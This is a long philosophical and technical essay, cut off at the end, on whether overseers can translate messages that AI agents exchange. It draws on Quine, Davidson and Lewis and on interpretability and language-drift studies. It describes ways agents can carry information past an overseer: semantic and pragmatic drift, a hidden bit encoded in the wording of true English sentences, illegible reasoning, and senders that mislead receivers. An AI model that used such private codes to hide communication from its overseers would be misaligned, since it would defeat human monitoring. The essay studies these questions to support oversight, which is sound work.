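Chalmers also has a way to avoid Davidson's doubts about whether machines have beliefs. A thermostat may not believe anything, but in a sense it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. He thinks states like these can explain much of what beliefs and desires explain.

A reliable thought log would make translation far easier. If the log showed that the sender had judged the object to be red just before it sent "a", the overseer could compare the message with the judgement. But someone would first have to establish that a particular activation pattern was the judgement that the object was red. This is the same translation problem, applied to a pattern inside one network instead of a message between two.

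The computational facts may also be too few to settle what a message means. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. He argued that when people there say "water", they are talking about that liquid, not H₂O, even if what happens in their heads is the same as in ours. Something similar can easily happen with networks. Suppose two factories install identical copies of the sample sender. In one, the first input comes from a camera and is 1 for red objects, while in the other it comes from a heat sensor and is 1 for hot objects. The weights and activations are the same, but "a" goes with red in the first factory and with hot in the second.

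Chalmers has three replies. The interpreter can include facts about the environment, although it may be hard to say in advance which ones matter, and some may be unknown. The interpreter can describe only "narrow" content, which depends on nothing outside the system. Lewis had made the same choice for beliefs in his postscripts. Or the interpreter can use environmental facts where they are available and descriptions like "the clear liquid around here" where they are not. For the two factories, the narrow translation of "a" would be something like "The first input is 1." This is true in both factories, but an overseer couldn't learn from it whether a machine is about to overheat.

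### Information and use

An interpreter needs a theory of what gives a state its content in order to get from computation to meaning. Chalmers finds two ideas at the centre of most existing theories. The first is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, so we should look at what causes it. The second is that a state represents whatever the system uses it to deal with, so we should look at its effects.

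To study information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. To study use, they change the activations and see what the network does. Chalmers describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) that combined the two. They trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes that could identify from its activations which squares held black and white pieces. When they altered the activations so that the probes classified a black piece as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

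The second step is needed because carrying information is very easy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. By deliberately leaving out a standard statistical correction, they found brain activity that seemed to track human emotions. The paper reports a similar effect in BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer predicted whether a film review was positive or negative much better than chance, but new probes trained on a version of BERT with random weights gave statistically indistinguishable results. Random layers can preserve information about the words in a text, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network computed what the probe detects.

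Requiring both information and use rules out many accidental correlations, but some of our earlier disagreements remain. Suppose again that all red objects in training were large, and that the sender responds to colour while the receiver responds to size. The information in "a" then supports translating it as "red", while its use supports "large". The requirement also doesn't rule out the colour-swap manual. The target is a red circle exactly when its twin is a blue one, so no probe could detect one without the other, and no intervention on the networks could separate their effects.

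Chalmers says it is widely believed that neither information nor use is sufficient alone. Information works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts like democracy. Use works better for those but often allows several readings. Theories that combine the two need a rule for which has priority when they conflict. For a protocol, this can mean deciding whether the sender or the receiver determines what a message means.

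### What training selected

A theory can base a sign's meaning on its history. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) that natural selection gives signs their content. Roughly, a sign means the condition that had to hold in the past for responses to it to have the effects that selection favoured. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. The slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms, because diving helped beavers survive only when there was danger.

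Training by reward resembles selection closely enough to make this approach tempting, and we can know a network's history in far more detail than that of beavers. An interpreter already relies on history in this way when using the reward to tell a faulty sender's mistakes from its normal use of a symbol.

Nicholas Shea, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao made this idea more precise for signalling games in "Content in Simple Signalling Systems" (2018). Their measure, functional content, reflects how much each state of the world helps keep a signal's use stable. For the earlier sender that exploited its receiver, the measure supports the conclusion that "a" means "red" and is sometimes false.

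But training history can't settle everything. Philosophers have long argued about what a frog represents when it snaps at any small dark thing that moves. Its ancestors survived because these things were usually flies, and so usually food, and the history of selection is the same whichever description we use. The same problem arises for the large red objects, even with a perfect record of training. Each update to the weights depended on the numbers that reached the network and on the reward, and these were the same whether we call the objects "red" or "large". We can test how the frozen sender responds to a small red circle, but the result is a fact about its present dispositions. Franke's definition is also historical, so it excludes such facts.

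A historical theory also allows the messages of two identical networks to mean different things. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by chance, an exact physical copy of himself. He denied that the copy would mean anything by its words, because it had never learned them. Such cases are less fanciful for networks. A developer can train one network to imitate another, average the weights of several, or continue training on a new task, and it is then unclear which history determines what the messages mean. On such a theory, an auditor who had a network's weights but not its training record could not say what its messages meant, however well the auditor could predict their effects.

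### Natural for whom?

Lewis eventually proposed the further principle he had left room for in 1974. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) and "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), he argued that some properties are more natural than others, in that things that share them really are alike. The most natural are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Any other property is less natural the longer its shortest definition in terms of these. If two interpretations are otherwise equally good, the one that assigns the more natural properties is correct.

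This gives Lewis an answer to proxy functions. "Snowy" may not be a very natural property, but it is more natural than "being what remains of the universe without some snowy thing". The colour-swap manual seems to fail for the same reason. "Blue" is as natural as "red", but the manual's translation of every message also has to mention the target's twin.

For Lewis, naturalness doesn't depend on anybody's point of view. But physics is a poor guide to everyday words, because many different surfaces look red and have little else in common. A translation of "a" in terms of the numbers that reach the sender might well have a shorter physical definition than "red" does. "Red" is an attractive translation because people find red things alike, but a network may not represent them as similar.

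The sample objects show how the ranking can vary between networks. We called red circles and blue squares "matched" and the other two kinds "mixed". A network that receives colour and shape as separate inputs has to combine them to compute whether an object is matched, while one that receives colour and matching has to combine those to compute the shape. A network without a hidden layer can't perform this combination, so a property that is basic for one network can be impossible for another to compute.

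The Othello network is a real case. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that very simple probes worked much better for "mine" and "yours" than for "black" and "white". The network predicts moves for both sides, so it seems to describe the board from the point of view of whoever is about to play. Any two of a piece's colour, whose turn it is and whether the piece is "mine" or "yours" determine the third, as with colour, shape and matching. People naturally record the colour, but "mine" or "yours" is easier to read from the network's activations.

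An overseer could therefore prefer whatever properties a network computes most simply. This seems the best version of the principle for machine protocols, but it is no longer Lewis's principle. The ranking of properties could also differ between the sender and the receiver, and then the principle wouldn't determine a single translation manual for both.

### Why the coordinates mean nothing by themselves

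When a message is a vector, it is natural to ask what each of its numbers stands for. The question usually has no answer unless we also consider how the receiver reads the vector. A receiver typically begins by multiplying the message *z* by a matrix of weights, *W*. For any invertible matrix *R*,

*Wz* = (*WR*⁻¹)(*Rz*)

If the sender transmits *Rz* instead of *z* and we replace the receiver's weights *W* with *WR*⁻¹, everything after the first multiplication stays the same.

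Suppose the sample sender transmits two numbers. The first is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for a circle and −1 for a square. Let *R* replace the two numbers with their sum and their difference:

| Object | Original message | Changed message |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Red square | (1, −1) | (0, 2) |
| Blue circle | (−1, 1) | (0, −2) |
| Blue square | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) |

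Suppose the receiver originally scores the red circle by adding the two numbers. With the changed weights, the red circle's score is the first number alone. In both cases, a message about a red circle gives it a score of 2. The other objects' scores also stay the same, so the receiver makes the same choices.

In the original code, the first number stands for colour. In the changed code, it is zero for both the red square and the blue circle, and it distinguishes the red circle from the blue square, so no single word for a colour or a shape will translate it. If an overseer reverses the number's sign, a message about a red circle becomes one about a blue circle in the original code, but one about a blue square in the changed code.

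An overseer can still recover the colour from the whole vector in the changed code, because the two numbers add up to 2 for red objects and −2 for blue ones. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make the general point that if we change the coordinates of a quantity inside a network and adjust the functions that use it, the new description is as faithful as the old one. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, a fixed rule converts one description into the other, and the translation of every whole message stays the same.

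Some designs do give the individual numbers a special role. Many networks set each negative number to zero, and if the sender does this just before transmitting, most choices of *R* would change the behaviour. The overseer should check for this step before labelling coordinates.

### 45,000 explanations of one small network

Perhaps a network's whole mechanism will show what a message means even if the message's coordinates don't. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from a network's weights and activations, which algorithm it carries out and where. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual tests lead to only one answer.

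They trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. If the inputs are "the object is red" and "the object is a circle", the output shows whether the object is mixed. There is more than one way to calculate this. A network could check that the object is red or a circle, but not both. Alternatively, it could look separately for red objects that aren't circles and circles that aren't red:

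| Object | Red or circle | Red and circle | Red, not circle | Circle, not red | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Red square | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Blue circle | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Blue square | no | no | no | no | no |

The first method uses the second and third columns, and the other uses the fourth and fifth. Both always give the right answer, so only a network's internals could show which one it uses.

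Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that could do the whole task on their own. They found 85 that made no mistakes. For each circuit, they listed every interpretation of its neurons as logical operations that was consistent with its activations. There were 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, and 45,543 in total.

In the second strategy, Méloux and colleagues started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network that might carry it out. They tested each possible placement with interchange interventions. If some neurons supposedly store the answer to "red or circle", the experimenter records their state for one object, inserts it while the network processes another, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The researchers tried only two algorithms but found 159 placements that passed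 every test, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The figures for the first strategy are undercounts because that search left out the largest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement that passed, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Networks that learned several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped at about four operations.

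The changed message in the previous table helps to explain how such rivals can coexist. Its first number is 2 for a red circle, 0 for a mixed object and −2 for a blue square. With a cutoff between 0 and 2, the number shows whether the object is both red and a circle, and with a cutoff between −2 and 0, it shows whether the object is red or a circle. The second number contains the steps of the other method in the same way. The example shows how much a reading can depend on where the interpreter puts the cutoff, but it doesn't guarantee that both methods would pass an interchange test, which also depends on what later layers do with the numbers.

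The totals exaggerate the disagreement about what the network computes. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network may do the same calculation twice. A circuit that works on its own also may not be the part the network normally uses. The two algorithms that passed the interchange tests are harder to dismiss, because those tests were meant to show what the network actually does.

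How far the result extends to large models is uncertain. Nobody can list all the circuits in a large model, but Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at a larger scale should explain why it would.

### Do better tests leave only one explanation?

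An obvious reply is that the tests were too weak, and a small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports this. In terms of the sample protocol, suppose two units inside the sender both switch on for red objects, and the sender sends "a" if either is on. The sender still works if we delete either unit. So by the circuit test there are three good explanations: the first unit produces the message, the second one does, or both do. Choosing the simplest doesn't help, because the first two are equally simple.

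If we now force the first unit on while the object is blue, the sender sends "a", which contradicts the explanation that mentions only the second unit. The same experiment on the second unit eliminates the other simple explanation, leaving only the correct one. The paper also proves that further tests can shrink but never enlarge the set of explanations that fit exactly. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations.

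*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore treats the uniqueness of an explanation as depending on the question as well as the network. An investigator has to state which questions the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure error. If several explanations still do equally well, the investigator should report all of them. A realist who thinks each network carries out one true algorithm can accept this advice, since the evidence must still distinguish that algorithm from the alternatives.

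Much depends on which explanations we allow. Sun and Toneva cite a result by Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) that if we allow any mapping between an algorithm's steps and a network's states, then, under mild assumptions, practically any network that does the task counts as carrying out any algorithm for it. The mapping alone can create the match between algorithm and network, much as a proxy function does in Quine's argument. Researchers avoid this by allowing only simple mappings, such as linear ones. This is a more technical form of Lewis's preference for natural properties, and we can again ask what makes a mapping simple.

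In response to Méloux and colleagues, Sun and Toneva ask instead whether two networks work in the same way, without requiring anyone to say what that way is. At a fixed level of description, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. To estimate whether two networks work in the same way, they make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect the task. They then test whether a network's internal representations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. They give the pair a score close to 1 if this comparison doesn't distinguish the two networks.

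To test the method on cases with known answers, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and produced 100 networks for each program. Four programs sorted the list and two counted. Networks that ran the same program had high scores with one another. Networks that ran different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with networks that ran counting programs. The method also gave sensible results on two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, which earlier researchers had found to solve the same problem in different ways. The models had to complete a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". The average score was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. A few pairs from different families had higher scores that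 Sun and Toneva could not fully explain.

This could help with protocols, because an overseer who understood one pair of agents could check whether the same account applied to another. The overseer would still need another way to translate the first pair's messages. Even if two senders had a perfect score, we might not know whether to translate their shared code in terms of red circles or blue twins.

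### What is left for Quine?

Most of the rivals that Méloux and colleagues found look like ordinary underdetermination. They passed a limited set of tests, and further interventions might eliminate many of them. Others may be true together, because the network does the same thing in two places or because two descriptions group its states differently. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics posit different things but predict the same observations. These cases fall short of Quine's stronger thesis, which requires rivals to pass every possible test and still disagree about whole messages.

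Changes of coordinates and proxy functions survive every test, but they do not affect the truth conditions of whole messages. The sender discussed earlier is a more serious candidate for indeterminacy, because one manual translates its message "ax" as "Red circles have been the most common" and another translates it as "The next object will be a red circle."

We can sometimes decide between these manuals by examining the network's internals. Suppose the sender keeps a count of past objects and separately computes a forecast that accounts for a regular cycle in the series. An overseer could change the forecast while leaving the count alone and see whether the message changed. Quine's linguist could never do that with a speaker's brain, and the result would be good evidence for one of the manuals.

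A simpler sender might compute its message directly from the count, with no separate forecast to change. Theories of content conflict here too. The message carries perfect information about the past and only uncertain information about the future, which favours the first manual. But the receiver uses it to bet on the next object, and training rewarded the pair only when the bet succeeded, which favours the second. Lewis could say that we need another principle to choose between the manuals, while Quine could say that we already have all the facts and they don't make either manual correct.

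Perhaps neither translation is right, just as "ax" in the original protocol was plausibly neither a statement nor a command. A translator into English has to choose a tense, even though the sender may have nothing that corresponds to one. But an overseer who wants to count false messages has to choose a translation, because if a blue square comes next, the message was false according to one manual and true according to the other.

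## Does the problem disappear when agents write in English?

If the sender wrote in English, it would have to choose a tense itself, writing either "Red circles have been the most common" or "The next object will be a red circle". The overseer would then seem to have nothing left to decide. Many agents built on language models exchange messages in English, and people normally read these messages at face value, translating each word as itself.

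Quine thought that reading someone's words at face value still relies on a translation manual. In "Ontological Relativity" (1968), he wrote that "radical translation begins at home". We usually assume that a neighbour means by a word what we mean by it. But if he calls a jacket "cool" on a hot day, we don't think he means its temperature. We make the exception because it lets us understand him better, and the same principle of charity guides a translator abroad.

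We rarely need such exceptions with a neighbour, because he learned his words from people who used them as we do, and others would correct him if he began to use them differently. A language model also learned from people's words, but when two models train together for a shared reward, nobody corrects their English as long as they succeed.

### Mrs Malaprop's listeners

Davidson went further than Quine in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986). The title comes from Mrs Malaprop, who says it in Sheridan's play *The Rivals* when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Her listeners may never have heard anyone use the words this way, but they can understand her at once.

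Davidson explains this with two theories. Before Mrs Malaprop speaks, the listener has a prior theory of how to interpret her, in which "epitaphs" means inscriptions on tombs. The passing theory is how the listener actually interprets this remark, taking "epitaphs" to mean epithets. Communication succeeds if the listener arrives at the passing theory that the speaker intended.

Philosophers had often assumed that literal meanings are systematic, shared by speaker and listener, and learned beforehand as conventions. Davidson argued that nothing meets all three conditions. Speaker and listener share a passing theory, which they didn't learn in advance. The prior theories they did learn in advance may differ. He concluded that "there is no such thing as a language", if a language is what those philosophers had supposed.

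Two speakers can communicate while sharing very little language. *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči* (Koťátko 2025) gives the example of a Czech and a German in the same prison cell in São Paulo who have to agree on a plan. Each knows only a few words of Portuguese and of the other's language, so they combine words from all three languages and fill the gaps with gestures. Davidson's general claim, as Lepore and Ludwig describe it, is that knowing a shared language is neither necessary nor sufficient for communication. The philosopher Michael Dummett objected that this would undermine Davidson's own project of explaining meaning through theories of truth for languages. Davidson could reply that such a theory describes how one person is speaking at one time.

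Two agents that train together can also develop a passing theory, even if all their words are English. Unlike Mrs Malaprop, who wants everyone in the room to understand her and whose mistakes are easy to hear, the agents need only understand each other, and their sentences may sound normal. An overseer who reads the transcript relies on a prior theory and may have no sign that the agents have abandoned it.

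### Do a model's words refer to anything?

Face-value reading also assumes that a model's words refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) defend this assumption in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* by comparing two cases in which someone comes across the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the first, ants crawling through sand happen to leave tracks in the shape of the words. In the second, a logic student called Luke texts the sentence, which is all he has ever read about Peano. The sentence is false, because the proof was Gödel's. Luke has still said something about Peano, whereas the ants haven't said anything.

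Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference, since he has practically none. Mandelkern and Linzen rely on an answer from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, which is that Luke's word has the right history. He got "Peano" from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. People who can't tell elms from beeches can still talk about elms, because their word comes from a community that uses it for elms. The text that a language model learns from has such a history too, so the model's words might refer to things it has never encountered. Mandelkern and Linzen think this depends on whether the model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, and they don't claim to have settled that question.

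In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag objects that history alone can't explain reference. English speakers learned "water" in the presence of H₂O, but also in the presence of oxygen, because every water molecule contains oxygen. So the history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. The problem resembles the one about "gavagai" and rabbit parts. Ostertag considers whether ordinary speakers might defer to chemists, who could reserve the word for pure samples of H₂O. But chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water, and even in the laboratory, what they count as water depends on the experiment.

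For Kripke, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Ostertag accepts that if a model can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require them, nothing in principle prevents its words from referring. His oxygen example is a good objection to the view that a word's history alone determines what it refers to. But people had connected "water" with H₂O before any model learned the word, and a model only has to take the word over from them. Whether it can do that depends on whether taking over a word requires an intention.

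### Are the outputs meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that meaning requires intentions and that language models don't have the right ones. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else sees the cricket bat and thinks she is talking about it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They extend the point to every word, because any string of marks could have countless meanings in different possible languages, and something has to connect it to one set of conventions.

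The intentions needn't be conscious. Sita has one concept for the bat that is an animal and another for the bat that is sports equipment, and her intention depends on which concept led her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has nothing comparable. Before the model processes a text, a program cuts it into pieces, sometimes fragments such as "Ja", "ck" and "son", and replaces each with a number. The model then learns to predict the next piece, much as a similar network could learn to predict sequences of amino acids. They add that the model uses the same vector for both senses of "bat".

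That last claim is true only of the vector the model starts with. Mandelkern and Linzen cite an experiment by Andy Coenen and colleagues (2019) on the language model BERT, whose context-dependent vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. So a model can distinguish the two kinds of bat internally, although this doesn't show that it intends anything. Koťátko raises a different difficulty, that people sometimes talk so automatically that describing their speech in terms of intentions would distort it. If so, strictly requiring intentions for meaning might imply that some human talk is meaningless too.

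Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through text on a screen, but can apparently refer to Peano. The example is good evidence that a speaker doesn't need to see or touch things to talk about them. It is weaker evidence about language models, because we naturally assume that Izzy, as a human being, has intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn from chatbots. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that a bat can, the reader assumes that "bat" means the animal, because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant. They call the meaning that readers supply in this way "ersatz meaning", and say that readers supply it by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text.

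An overseer can use ersatz meaning without settling the debate, provided that the agents still use the words as people do. Neither side's theory guarantees that they do. If two agents began to use "tree" for the ground, the word's history would still lead back to trees, but anyone who relied on that history would misunderstand the agents. Kripke allowed for breaks in a word's history, as when someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. An overseer can discover such a break only from how the agents use the word.

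### Codes without a human history

Nobody used the sample protocol's "a" to mean anything before the agents did, so it has no human reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine a similar limit on text from language models. They first compare a model to a photocopier. A copied page of a biography still refers to Shakespeare, even if the wind blew the original into the machine. New sentences can inherit meaning too. If a program replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with "Plato", the result is false but meaningful, because the name and the sentence structure both come from human text.

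This explanation doesn't work when a model invents a new name for a new thing, because there is no earlier use of the name to copy. Lederman and Mahowald argue that we could easily explain such names if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. Some philosophers hold that a system has these whenever attributing them explains its behaviour well. A model could meet that standard fairly easily, but Davidson set stricter conditions for machines.

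An abbreviation can fall between English and an invented code. If one agent writes "Let RC stand for a red circle", a reader can connect "RC" with ordinary English. If "RC" became common during training without any definition, its letters are only a clue to its meaning, and the overseer has to test how the agents use it, just as with "a".

### How reward changes English

English can drift from normal usage when training rewards agents only for completing a task. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) describes an experiment with two translation systems already trained on human text. The first translated a text into an intermediate language, and the second translated that into the final language. Further training by reward made the intermediate language drift dramatically.

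*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguished three kinds of drift. In its experiments, a speaker described a cartoon scene of two children, Mike and Jenny, and a listener had to tell it from another scene. The networks were much simpler than current language models, but the distinctions remain useful.

In structural drift, the text stops being grammatical, as when one speaker produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. In semantic drift, words change meaning, as when another speaker produced "the tent is in the tree", apparently using "tree" for the ground.

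Pragmatic drift is harder to notice, because every sentence can be fluent and true. One speaker used "Mike has a hat" to pick out the target picture, although Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only guess which picture was meant, but the speaker's training partner chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair might have used the sentence to mean that Mike had a yellow hat, or even that the target picture was darker.

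They tested each speaker with its training partner and with people, collecting 400 human answers per speaker. These are the results for pairs of similar pictures, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Speaker | Success with training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Invented code with no training on English | 98% | 50% |
| Trained only to write captions | 77% | 78% |
| Caption writer retrained by reward | 82% | 62% |
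| The same, with a penalty for departing from its original English | 79% | 69% |
| Trained on captions and the game together | 94% | 71% |
| Unchanged caption writer, with reward used only to choose among 20 captions | 83% | 86% |

Retraining the caption writer by reward made it more successful with its partner but less successful with people. The penalty helped, but people still did better with captions from a speaker that had never trained for the game. The last speaker in the table did best with people because its reward could change only which caption it sent, not how it wrote them.

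Agents may still develop a private code when they only choose among good captions. Lazaridou and colleagues gave a speaker only captions that people had written for the target picture. When reward trained only the choice of caption, the partner agent was right 88% of the time and people 92%. When reward also changed both agents' vision networks, the partner's success rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. That fall is only about twice the sampling error, if they again collected 400 answers per condition. But the caption "Mike has a hat" comes from these tests, and it shows how a partner can learn more than a person can from the same true sentence.

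Suppose that, in a version of the sample protocol, the sender has to distinguish a light red circle from a dark one using only true English sentences about colour and shape. It could write "There is a red circle" for the light one and "There is a circle, and it is red" for the dark one. An overseer would correctly give both sentences the same translation, but would miss the one bit of information that the receiver gets from the wording.

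One possible remedy is to train the speaker with a fixed listener that has learned from human captions. When Lazaridou and colleagues tried this, people's success with the reward-trained speaker (with the penalty) rose from 69% to 75%. But their success with the speaker trained on captions and the game together fell from 71% to 68%, so the remedy wasn't reliable.

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) studied pairs in which one agent writes instructions and the other carries them out. It proved that training on several tasks at once eliminates drift in one family of signalling games, and found that it reduced drift in a complex strategy game. One reason may be that an odd use of "tree" can be harmless in one task but cause failures in another where trees matter. More tasks wouldn't necessarily discourage the code based on wording, because its sentences all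 keep their normal meanings.

### Reasoning that readers can't follow

Current language models often write long passages of reasoning before they answer. These passages resemble messages from a model to itself, because what it writes early affects what it writes later. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from late 2025, used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics problems. In several training set-ups, especially those that made word choice more random, the models reached high accuracy even though their reasoning contained nonsensical words.

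The strange words might do nothing, like an "um" in conversation. They might also help the model in a way that ordinary words could, or carry information that a reader can't recover. An experimenter could replace them with ordinary words, or with strange words from the model's reasoning about another problem, and see whether accuracy falls. As with the blanked caches discussed earlier, a change can disrupt a model even if what it removes had no particular content.

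Reasoning can also be hard to use even when it contains no nonsense. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) evaluated 84,000 passages of reasoning from 12 models. They gave weaker models incomplete passages and measured how well they could finish the task. Reasoning from the best-performing models and from the most efficient ones helped weaker models least. In mathematics and logic, reasoning that helped more was also easier for weak monitors to verify, though this relationship was less strong for factual reasoning.

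These results don't show that the stronger models had changed the meanings of words. A mathematician's notes can be hard for a student to continue because they leave out steps, even if every word has its usual meaning. Omitted steps are a serious problem for an overseer who uses a weaker model as a monitor, but a new translation manual won't supply them.

### When agents pass vectors

Language models that relay vectors don't have to choose words at all. Suppose a sender gives the word "red" a probability of 60% and "blue" 40%. In a system that passes averaged word embeddings, it sends a mixture of the two words' vectors. If the vector for "red" is (1, 0) and the vector for "blue" is (0, 1), the message is:

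0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.4)

If an overseer translates the message as the nearest word, "red", they can't tell how unsure the sender was, because "red" would also be the nearest word if the sender were 99% sure. The receiver can still use that information. If the sender had written "red" in English, the receiver would have had no more information than the overseer.

In this case, the overseer could recover the probabilities from the two numbers. Real embeddings contain many more numbers, and a cache contains vectors from several layers of the model, which needn't be mixtures of word embeddings. As with any vector message, the individual numbers have no fixed meaning apart from how the receiver uses them. The overseer can at least test whether the cache's content matters by swapping in the cache from a different example, as Cheng and colleagues did. This can show that a cache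 carries facts, but it doesn't translate them.

The argument from history is also weaker for vectors. The vectors for "red" and "blue" come from words that people have used for centuries, but nobody has ever used (0.6, 0.4) to refer to anything. The overseer can use English to form first guesses about the message, but must then test them as with any other machine protocol.

### When should a reader stop taking words at face value?

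If an outsider who never trained with the sender understands its English about as well as its partner does, that is a good sign that the words have kept their ordinary use. The outsider must also be good at the task. In the picture game, people were right 97% of the time on similar pictures when another person chose a caption that distinguished the target, so the game's difficulty doesn't explain their poor results with some of the trained speakers. The outsider can sometimes be a model, since Lazaridou and colleagues found that a fixed listener trained on human captions predicted people's success fairly well.

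Rewording the messages tests whether the receiver relies on something other than their ordinary meaning. A receiver that relies only on ordinary meaning should do just as well when each message is rewritten in a standard form that means the same in English. In the example of the light and dark circles, both messages would become "There is a red circle", and the receiver's success would fall from 100% to 50%.

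A word also needs testing in situations where its ordinary use and a possible new use would differ, just as a small red circle tested whether "a" meant "red" or "large". If a copy of the sender from before joint training is available, comparing it with the current sender would show whether the use of the word has changed.

A single odd message is usually not enough to give up the face-value reading. Suppose an overseer is 99% confident that a sender still uses "tree" for trees. On that assumption, the sender would say "the tent is in the tree" of a tent on the ground only 2% of the time, by mistake. If it now used "tree" for the ground, it would do so 90% of the time. After one such message, the probability that the word has changed is:

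(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 31%

The face-value reading is still the better hypothesis. After a second such message about another tent, the probability that "tree" means "ground" rises to about 95%, and the overseer should translate it that way.

This calculation assumes that the two mistakes would be independent. If the sender's vision network regularly confuses grass with leaves, it could repeat the mistake many times without any change in what "tree" means. Davidson describes a similar choice about a companion who calls a ketch a "yawl" and may have misjudged the boat in the fog or may use the word differently. A clear picture would help, and so would showing the sender a tent that really is in a tree, to see whether it has a different word for that.

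"Mike has a hat" is harder, because retranslating "Mike" or "hat" wouldn't explain the partner's success. The overseer would need to find out what else distinguished the pictures for which the speaker chose that sentence. Until then, the overseer can tell that the face-value reading leaves something out, but not what it is.

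## What can overseers claim to understand?

An overseer who says "We understand these messages" could mean at least five things. If the message is "ax" from the sample protocol, the overseer might claim to know what the receiver will do next, what the sender saw, what would happen if someone altered the message, how the agents would use it with unfamiliar objects, or what the agents are trying to achieve. An overseer can be right about one of these and wrong about the others, so each claim needs its own test.

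### Five claims and their tests

| Claim about "ax" | Test | What rival translations disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver will pick the red circle. | Predict its picks in fresh rounds. | Nothing, as long as the objects are like those in training |
| The sender saw a red circle. | Guess the object from the message, then look at the object. | Whether "a" reports colour, or size, or something else that went with colour in training |
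| If "bx" replaces "ax" in transit, the receiver will pick the blue circle. | Replace messages at random and watch. | Nothing about whole messages, but a dictionary and a list disagree about what a missing symbol would do |
| The sender would also send "ax" for a small red circle. | Freeze the networks and show them new objects. | "Red" and "large" give opposite predictions |
| The sender is trying to help the receiver. | Examine the rewards, and see what the sender does when misleading the receiver no longer pays. | Whether a false message is a mistake or a lie, and sometimes whether it is false at all |

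Predicting the receiver doesn't require a translation. An overseer could number the objects and write "After 'ax', expect a pick of object 1."

Knowing what the receiver will do doesn't show what the sender saw. If the sender's camera breaks and it starts sending symbols at random, the receiver will still pick the red circle after every "ax", even though the symbols no longer depend on the target. The reverse happened in Lowe and colleagues' experiment, where messages carried information about the sender's next action but didn't affect what the other agent did.

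Accurate predictions don't show what altering a message would do. If the receiver can see the target and ignores the channel, it will still pick the red circle after every "ax", but replacing "ax" with "bx" won't change its choice.

Claims about intentions go furthest beyond the evidence. The sender that exploited its receiver and the honest sender with a faulty camera produced the same log. An overseer could predict every pick, and the effect of every altered message, without knowing which of them was sending. Nobody can test the claim that a sender "means well" until someone says what would count against it. An overseer who wants to call a sender honest should therefore make a testable prediction, such as that the sender will stop sending "a" for blue objects once it can see properly.

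### What every adequate translation agrees on

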